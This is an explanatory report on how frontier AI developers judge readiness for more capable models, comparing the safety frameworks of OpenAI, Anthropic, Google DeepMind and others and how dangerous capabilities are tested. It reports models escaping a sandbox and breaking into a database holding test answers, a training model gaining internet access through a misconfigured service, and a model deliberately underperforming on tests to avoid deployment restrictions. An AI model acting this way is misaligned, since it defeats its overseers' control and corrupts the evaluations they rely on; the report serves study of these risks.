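# Readiness of AI Developers for More Capable Models: How It Is Assessed and What Signs of Falling Behind Mean

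## What it means to be ready for a more capable model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each new model can usually do more than the last, and some of its new abilities may be dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers therefore build safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance of severe harm from a model. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does, isolating it from the internet, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. A developer is ready for a more capable model if, before the capability arrives, it has put the safeguards that model needs in place and shown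 that they work.

The last clause of that definition is awkward because nobody knows exactly what capability will arrive, or when. This uncertainty comes from how companies make these models.

### How a new model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. During pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through a neural network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

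Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then connect the model to other software, such as content filters or tools for browsing the web and running code.

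After that, the developer deploys the model. Internal deployment means the developer's own staff and systems use it, whether or not the public has access. External deployment, or release, makes it available to customers or to everyone. Developers usually publish a system card at release, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Some models are used internally for months before release, and some are never released.

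Engineers choose a model's training data, the size of its network and the tasks to reward, but its abilities develop during training, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. The results can suddenly change the developer's assessment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had changed its view of Astra, an unreleased model. The night before, it had concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had the most dangerous level of hacking ability described in its rules. After more than three further weeks of testing, OpenAI decided that Astra did reach that level.

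Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. How much a test reveals depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. Better software around a model can also add to its abilities after training. Bengio and colleagues describe a newer problem, which is that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is in use.

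### Ready for what?

Readiness is defined by a capability and the safeguards that go with it, and a change in either can change whether a developer is ready. It is therefore not a trait of the company, like conscientiousness. A small developer with modest safeguards may be ready for a modest model. If a new model turns out stronger than expected, even a large and careful developer can stop being ready within a week, without anyone there doing their job worse than before.

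Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models inside an isolated environment, known as a sandbox. The models got out and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and also held the answers to the test. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. This conclusion is about whether a safeguard is adequate for a particular level of capability, and the same sandbox may well have been good enough for the models of a year earlier.

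The idea of setting thresholds and matching safeguards in advance goes back at least to 2023, when the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify risk thresholds, commit to particular measures at each, and be prepared to pause if those measures were not in place. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due, and a safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds and what it must do when a model reaches them. OpenAI set two such thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones.

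Safeguards rarely eliminate risk, so a finding of readiness always includes a judgement that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is small enough. That judgement needs evidence that the safeguards work. If no one has tried to fool a monitoring system, for example, nobody has shown that it works. Some developers are moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous as theirs. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the risks from its models and of its measures against them.

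### Training, internal use and release

A company has to make at least three decisions about a model: whether to keep training it, whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it. Each needs different evidence to justify a yes, so asking only whether the company is ready for the model is too broad. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

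A developer knows least about a model's behaviour during training, when that behaviour is still changing, so safety at this stage has to depend mostly on containment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. The evidence of readiness is that those attacks fail and that monitors catch a model trying to get out. Things can go wrong before any customer uses the model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The possibility of such incidents is one reason OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development for a model that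 reaches Critical, even if the company has no plans to release it.

When developers use a model internally, they deliberately remove much of its containment. Staff want it to do real work, so they may give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. The developer then has to rely far more on monitoring the model live and on alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Transformer also warns that an employee with access to a version without guardrails could misuse it, and that a model writing the code for its successors' experiments could quietly spoil those experiments.

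Outsiders see little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found external oversight limited. It proposed that developers disclose what internally deployed models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. A company can have much more than the public sees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and examined three unreleased models, all of which had finished training between July and October.

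Releasing a model gives strangers access to it, and some of them will be malicious. Readiness for release therefore depends on whether the model's refusals hold when people try to trick it, and whether the developer can detect and cut off users who get through. Good results on these measures are little evidence that the developer is ready to train the model, because a model that refuses every malicious user can still break out of a badly built test environment without any such user being involved.

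A company that is ready to release a model is not necessarily ready for the other two decisions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but that it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs and had restarted a large paused run only four days earlier. These positions are compatible because OpenAI had been testing Astra for weeks and would release it behind filters and monitors, whereas a training run produces a model that nobody has tested. In August, OpenAI had also been keeping many research workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It later faced the more familiar situation with a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it trained but then held back from release.

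### What "not on track" can mean

Critics and employees often say that a developer is not on track to be ready, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Sometimes they mean that the company is behind its own schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals with target dates. In May 2026 the company moved one of them, the first phase of some exploratory security research, from 15 May to 30 September. Anthropic said it had put the resources into a broader hardening of its systems, which it expected to do more for safety. If that was right, the delay left the company better protected than meeting the date would have. A missed deadline is easy to see but hard to interpret, partly because a company that sets its own dates can choose easy ones.

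A company that breaks its own rules faces a different charge from one that has fallen behind. If OpenAI released a model at the High threshold without sufficient safeguards, it would be in breach even if its projects were running well. Anthropic's changed date was not a breach, because the roadmap is openly subject to revision. Establishing a breach requires the text of the rule and the facts of the case, which makes the charge more definite than most. But the developer writes the rule and may change it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

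The most serious criticism of a developer is that its safeguards fall short of what safety requires, whatever it promised to do. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 was mainly of this sort. No document can settle such a claim, because it depends on how capable the model is, who might misuse it and how, and how much residual risk is tolerable, and informed people disagree about all of these. Developers sometimes concede the gap themselves, however. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. It is hard to read this as anything but an admission that following the existing framework was no longer enough.

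A hypothetical developer called Larkfield wrote a framework two years ago that forbids releasing any model that could substantially help a hacker until the model's refusals have withstood two months of expert attack. Its roadmap gives the end of March as the deadline for this testing. Larkfield finishes in February, the refusals hold, and the model goes on sale in April. Meanwhile, since January, its engineers have been using a stronger successor that has access to the internet and the company's code. This successor can break into other companies' systems unprompted. Larkfield did not foresee such a model when it wrote the framework, so it set no rule about internal use, and nobody monitors the successor. An inspector who compared Larkfield's conduct with its published commitments would find no missed deadline or broken rule, yet Larkfield is not ready for the model its own staff are using.

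### How fast capability has grown

Preparing in advance would matter less if models improved slowly, since a developer could wait for a dangerous ability to appear and then build the safeguard. The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is very rough, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

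METR's chart showed the time horizon, or the length of tasks AI models can handle, doubling roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of eight months, meaning it takes that long to develop, test and put in place. A developer that starts today has to design it for models that can handle tasks four times as long as today's models can.

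There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the time-horizon curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive, but it affects the growth since then less, because that growth is on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Naam's more current objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. At OpenAI, the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's November 2026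 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

The evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR estimated that scores on the company's benchmark index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two large caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most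 useful. The figure still bears directly on readiness because, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI doubles its research pace, producing two years of progress in one. In August the company did not believe it had reached that point. METR's range for the overall speed-up in October was 1.3 to 3 times, with a doubling near the middle.

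Such averages can also hide how quickly one danger grows. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. A developer that had waited to reach High before starting on the safeguards for Critical would have had about seven months to build them.

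## How company safety frameworks define readiness

Developers write the rules that first determine when they must start work on a safeguard and what they must do if it is late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies, whose recurring elements include capability thresholds, the safeguards due at each threshold, conditions for halting development if a worrying capability arrives before its safeguards, a timetable for testing, and a procedure for updating the policy.

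OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks at least once. The procedure for updating a framework matters because some of these rewrites changed what the company has to do before it can call itself ready.

### What OpenAI tracks, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only very large harms. In version 2, of April 2025, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

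1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI's ability to the harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for the harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale just described.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it once it has begun.

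The three capabilities that pass are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on its own successors.

The second criterion also excludes any danger that nobody can yet measure, however bad it might be. OpenAI puts several such dangers into a separate group of "research categories", including a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its safeguards. These categories have no High or Critical threshold, so a model that became very good at undermining safeguards would not trigger a duty to stop on that basis alone. The framework does connect them to the tracked categories. If a model is already High or Critical in cybersecurity, for example, the argument for its safeguards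 must hold despite any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It reasoned that many of the risks need society-wide solutions and that it could handle the rest through its usage policies, which forbid political campaigning with its products. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond too but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, again covers a version of the risk, with tiers for "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presented this document as an account of how it meets California's and the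 European Union's rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### High and Critical, category by category

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without a human, once someone has connected it to the equipment.

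In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

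OpenAI measures self-improvement by a model's effect on the company's own research. High means that the model helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation of model improvement completed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, and relying on it is worrying because, by the time several months of fivefold progress had confirmed it, the company would already have made more than a year's progress in capabilities at the 2024 pace.

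OpenAI's requirements for a High model vary by type of risk. A High model in biology needs strong security around its weights and strong protection against misuse before outsiders get access. A High model in cybersecurity needs both of those, and also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because a model that can hack well might get past the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. For self-improvement, the entry at High lists only the security controls. OpenAI treats that threshold mainly as a milestone, by which it should have made "significant progress" on the large investments in safety research and security that Critical would require. Tying preparation for one threshold to the arrival of an earlier one is sensible in principle, but OpenAI attached no amount, date or test to the progress, so it would be hard to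 show that the company had fallen short.

OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It does not specify how early this work must start, so a company whose safeguard takes eight months to build could honour the commitment and still be several months late.

### The instruction to halt

OpenAI's framework requires the company to protect a model during development if the model has reached the Critical level or if OpenAI forecasts that it will. For all three categories, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

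OpenAI's framework contains pages of illustrative safeguards and a list of required security practices, but they are for High models. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified a standard for Critical models, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Until then, the framework requires OpenAI to stop development if a model reaches Critical.

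How strong that rule is depends on what counts as a specified standard, and OpenAI did not write down where the standard has to appear or how detailed it must be. On a strict reading, the company would have to write a standard comparable in detail to the one for High and put it through the procedure for amending the framework. On a loose reading, an internal document that staff finish in a week could end the halt. The general rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk during development would still apply afterwards, but the company would be judging compliance in private instead of visibly halting development. The ambiguity began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

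OpenAI might also fail to discover during training that a model has become Critical. It must test models before deployment, including internal deployment of an agent that substantially advances the frontier. Testing during training is not mandatory in the same way. OpenAI picks a checkpoint to examine if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Its duty to protect a Critical model during development therefore depends on someone having suspected that the model might become Critical.

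### From the 2023 version to the missing third one

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and described it as a living document. It had four risk levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards. The company could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards applied, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

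Version 2 dropped this method, which could understate a model's capabilities. A model that has learned to refuse may score low on a capability test only because it refused, and a determined attacker might get round the refusal. OpenAI now tries to measure what the model could do with almost no refusals, then assesses each safeguard separately. It records the results in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and acknowledges that this parallels Anthropic's approach. It also drew on Meta's framework for its five criteria. Such borrowing can spread loopholes as well as good ideas between companies.

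The better method came with a less definite rule. Once the company has run the tests, whether a score is medium or high has a yes-or-no answer, but whether safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a risk is a matter of judgement. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds version 2 clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on misalignment during internal use. But it argues that the passages on safeguards do not amount to much of a commitment, because they generally give no level of assurance. That criticism seems fair, since a promise to make a risk small enough can bind a company only if someone has said how small the risk must be and how sure the company has to be.

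OpenAI has been working on a successor to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework since the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI said the revision would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so version 2 still seems to be in force more than a year and a half after OpenAI adopted it.

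In the meantime, OpenAI has adopted practices that are not in its framework. Since August, for example, staff who receive a highest-priority alert about a model's behaviour have had 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more concrete than any halting rule in the framework and probably does more for day-to-day safety. But because it is not part of the framework, OpenAI could relax it without amending or breaching the framework.

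### Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it went

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set security and deployment standards for each level. It turned readiness into a public rule more directly than any company had before. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause the training of stronger ones until the safeguards caught up.

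Version 2, of October 2024, retained the promise and set out the steps. Anthropic would test a model against a list of capability thresholds. If it could not show that the model was below a threshold, it would apply the next level of safeguards. If those were not ready, it would use interim measures that gave comparable protection. If that was impossible too, it would withdraw the model from users or, if the failure was in security, delete the weights. It would also not train any model of equal or greater capability until the required security was in place.

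Anthropic's rules affected its decisions, but the company could also change them. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. One can argue in defense of the change that such insiders are extremely hard to stop and that the danger at this level came mostly from less capable attackers. The timing was still unfortunate, because outsiders have less reason to trust a company's next standard when it edits the current one just before having to meet it.

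Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, was a much larger change. It divided the policy into company plans, which Anthropic intends to carry out whatever its competitors do, and industry recommendations, which it thinks all developers of comparable models would have to follow to keep the risk low. Most of the old mapping from capabilities to safeguards is now in the recommendations. Anthropic's own obligations centre on its Risk Reports and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

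Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to pausing whenever its safeguards are inadequate. The company would delay development if it judged the risk of catastrophe to be serious and also believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. Without such a lead, the policy does not require it to wait.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic expected in 2023. Tests could often no longer show that a model was safe, but they did not show that it was dangerous either, so a rule based on crossing a threshold gave little guidance during the long period when models were near it. The highest levels of security were also a problem, because protecting against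 the best-resourced state hackers may be impossible for any company without government help. Finally, Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but they had done so more slowly than it wished.

Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were failing to keep up with capabilities. He worried that, without definite thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the new policy leaves out close races, where a promise to pause matters because safeguards are most likely to be rushed. A company with a comfortable lead can wait, and might do so without having promised anything.

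The value of the promise depends mainly on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would change what others do. If competitors or governments would respond, Anthropic lost leverage by dropping the promise. If they would carry on, Anthropic might lose its position by pausing and make the world little safer, and a promise its leaders did not intend to keep would have been worse than none. There is little evidence either way, because Anthropic never invoked the pause while the promise stood. The new arrangement does make readiness easier to assess. Anthropic now publishes what it thinks safety requires next to what it plans to do, so readers can identify any shortfall from Anthropic's own statements. The old policy had no place for acknowledging a shortfall, because it was written on the assumption that the two would match.

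### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe the points at which a model, without further safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Despite the name, these levels are not equivalent to Critical in OpenAI's scheme, and several are closer to High.

The framework's most useful contribution is its treatment of timing. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. It initially aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that includes better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model. The margin between the alert and the critical level has to cover any progress the model might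 make before the next test, and it ought to cover the time needed to build safeguards too. If tests are three months apart and a safeguard takes six months to build, the alert threshold would have to be set about nine months before the critical level, in case the model crossed the threshold the day after a test. At the pace of recent progress, that is a very wide margin, and a developer that set it honestly would be responding to models that looked fairly harmless.

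After an alert, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, released in February 2025, added recommended security levels for different capabilities and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The third, released in September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a kind of risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework five months earlier. It also extended safety case reviews from releases to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the deployment goes ahead.

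### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Meta is to hold back a model rated High until safeguards reduce the risk, and to stop developing one rated Critical. But the Critical rating applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which may be a hard condition to meet once several companies have similar models. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI set numerical targets. It aimed to keep the rate at which a model answers restricted questions below 1 in 20, and its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK below 1 in 2. Anyone can check such figures, but they describe the model's behaviour with its safeguards on, the same weakness that led OpenAI to abandon its earlier method. Chinese developers have relied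 more on collective commitments and state regulation. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks, with "red lines" that models should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It resembles Google DeepMind's approach, but it does not bind the companies that make China's leading commercial models.

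### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about how a company may respond to another developer's weaker safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, and it must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

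The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to existing risk. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, refusing to help does little good, and the refusals may hinder legitimate biologists. This reasoning is sound for a single case but less so when several companies apply it in turn, because each can correctly find that its own model adds little risk while the total grows. A second unguarded model may also add risk because it is cheaper, easier to use or better at a step where the first one failed.

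The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer stops two companies bound by it from repeatedly undercutting each other, since only the one with the stronger safeguards could weaken them. But both could still weaken their safeguards until they were slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer in the market, which may have no framework at all.

Under OpenAI's framework, its safety advisers are also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment. None of the special conditions applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could conclude that fewer safeguards were sufficient, partly because of a rival's model, without making a formal adjustment that it would have to announce.

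Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause with different conditions. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 3 made the competitive situation part of the policy's basic design, so Anthropic needs no special exception when it falls short of its recommendations to the industry. Google DeepMind's wording is the broadest. Its framework describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It doesn't require the company to make any finding beforehand or any announcement afterwards.

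The table sets out the main provisions of the three frameworks, with Anthropic's policy before and after the change of February 2026.

| Framework | What triggers a duty | What the developer owes | Who decides | What allows an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will reach Critical | At High, security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board of directors can reverse the decision | A rival's release without comparable safeguards, under the conditions on confirmation, overall risk, disclosure and relative protection |
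| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Anthropic cannot show that a model falls short of a capability threshold | The next level of safeguards, or interim measures of comparable strength; otherwise restriction of the model and a pause in training | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A rival that passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards, if Anthropic acknowledges the risk and presses for regulation |
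| Anthropic, version 3 (from February 2026) | The schedule for Risk Reports and the dates in the roadmap; for a delay, a serious risk of catastrophe combined with a significant lead | The company plans, published assessments of risk, and work towards the dated goals | Anthropic's leadership | Lack of a significant lead removes the duty to delay; Anthropic may also revise its goals |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | An early-warning test raises an alert, or a model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A response plan, then an adequate safety case before release and before some large internal deployments | A corporate governance body | Adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

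## How developers decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold

A framework describes its thresholds in words, such as a model giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean having novices try to make a weapon with the model's help. Developers instead measure something they hope correlates with the danger, then use the score to argue that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold.

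### From a threat to a score

The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. OpenAI divides a biological attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. For cybersecurity, it studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

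Testers then look for proxy tasks, which require the same skills without causing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a model built for programming, pairs each of the three hacking skills with a test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into a small target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In CVE-Bench, it attacks real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. In the cyber range, it links several break-ins to reach a goal in a simulated company network.

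All three tests omit things that matter in a real attack. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range lacks the defenders and clutter of a real network. OpenAI therefore considers success on all three necessary, but not sufficient, for a High rating in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the actual danger threshold. For one biology test, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures from their own practice and planted errors in them. Twelve experts with doctorates tried to find and fix the errors, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold. Setting the threshold beforehand is useful because a company with a finished model to sell could easily find reasons to dismiss a high score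 as harmless.

OpenAI calls automated tests of this kind scalable evaluations because it can run them on every model, even when releases are frequent. Deep dives are slower studies that check whether the automated results reflect the model's real capabilities. They include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the automated results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may stop there, so a flawed automated test could let a dangerous model through without closer study.

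OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) illustrates how a deep dive can show how much a model helps and who could use that help, which a multiple-choice test would not. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

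In the last step, developers judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI has no formula for combining the results. This is sensible because tests can be faulty, but it also means that the indicative thresholds are not binding.

### Why OpenAI treats a score as a lower bound

A model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to bring out its abilities. OpenAI uses its strongest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and keep working through a long task) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the model still refuses, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking scored below similar models because it refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time.

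Small technical changes can also hide a model's abilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was partway through testing ChatGPT agent when the product began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches. Its scores on the affected questions fell below those of o3, an older OpenAI model, although the underlying model was presumably as capable as before.

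OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in the world, because an attacker may have months to work with the model and may find better scaffolding than the developer had. But scores can be too high if a model finds the answers online, so OpenAI switches off browsing in some tests. More importantly, a lower bound on performance at a proxy task is not a lower bound on danger, because the proxy may be much easier than the real task.

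A test can also underestimate a model's ability because the model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's framework requires testers to find a method that overcomes such behaviour or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. A low score is weaker evidence of low ability if the model could tell that it was being tested.

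### Failure proves less than success

If a model breaks into a well-defended network even once without help, it has the ability to do so. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it the wrong tools, or that it was unlucky. Even bad luck is harder to rule out than one might expect.

Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest *p* that the failures leave open at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

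(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

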